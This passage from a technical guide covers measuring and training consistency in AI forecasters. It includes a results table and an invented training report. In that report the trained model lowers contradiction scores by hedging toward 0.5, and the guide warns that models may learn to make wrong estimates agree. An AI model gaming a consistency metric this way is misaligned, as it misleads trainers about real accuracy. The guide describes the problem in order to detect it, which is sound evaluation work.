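| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.34 | 0.89 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average residual, but GLM's appears to be mostly noise. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM more than Gemini, whose contradictions largely remain when the wording changes. The persistent part of the residual mostly varied from question to question, so no single correction would remove it. The intervals are wide because the estimates rest on only 57 sets of records, and because GPT had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus had four.

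In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual is still useful for choosing which answers a person should check first, but it doesn't show which estimate to keep. When the residual was above 0.5, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

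A trainer can run the same analysis before and after consistency training. If the noise falls and the persistent residual doesn't, the model has become steadier without becoming more coherent. Training on this family may weaken the link with accuracy, because the model could learn to make two wrong estimates agree.

### An invented report

Suppose a team trains a forecaster on paraphrase and negation tests. It holds out the conditional rule and questions with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 1. These invented figures are the team's report:

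| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, fresh tests from trained families | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Violation, held-out families | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Squared forecast error | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 | 30% | 62% |

The model improved on fresh tests from the families it was trained on, so it hasn't just memorised questions, but hardly any of the improvement carried over to other rules. With 200 held-out tests and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the individual changes, a fall of 0.01 is within the margin of error.

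The model also hedges by moving its forecasts toward 0.5. This could be right if it had been overconfident, but moving them by the right amount would have lowered the error. Suppose events that it used to give 0.8 happened 65% of the time. The average squared error on those questions was 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25. If the model now gives them 0.5, it is underconfident and the error is still 0.25. A forecast of 0.65 would have lowered the error to 0.2275.

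The very low violation is further evidence of this. If the original answers varied by 0.05 with the wording, a coherent model with the same noise would have a violation of about 0.056 on these two families. A result of 0.02 means the answers now vary less or their errors have become correlated. A model that answers 0.5 whatever the wording would produce this effect.

The team should return to the original weights and strengthen the anchor, preferably with labelled questions on the same subjects as the tests. If the share of forecasts near 0.5 still rises and the error doesn't fall, it should lower λ, the weight on consistency. It should also move the four-outcome questions into training, because a model that always answers 0.5 fails them. It should keep the conditional rule held out and add a new held-out family to replace the four-outcome questions. Finally, the team should average several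 answers from the original model. If that lowers the error as much as the new training does, the training may not be worth doing.

### When to stop a run

The trainer should set the stopping conditions before the run, when no disappointing result needs explaining away. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, not established standards. Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint if any of these happens:

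- The labelled error rises by more than its margin of error at two checks in a row.
- The share of forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6, the share beyond 0.01 or 0.99, or the rate of refusals rises by 10 percentage points without a fall in labelled error.
- An audited fault, such as sycophancy, rises by more than its margin of error.
- More than half of a sample of failed tests turn out to be invalid.

Further training on the battery is no longer useful once the violation on fresh tests reaches the noise floor, or if that violation keeps falling over five checks while the results on the held-out families and the labelled error do not change. The trainer can then keep the checkpoint with the lowest labelled error, provided it passes the behaviour audit.

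That checkpoint's score will be slightly too good, because the trainer chose it partly because it happened to do well on those questions. The final measurement therefore needs a second labelled set and at least one family of tests, neither of which has been used to make decisions during the run. If the result leads the trainer to change the method and try again, the next run needs a new labelled set and a new family of tests.
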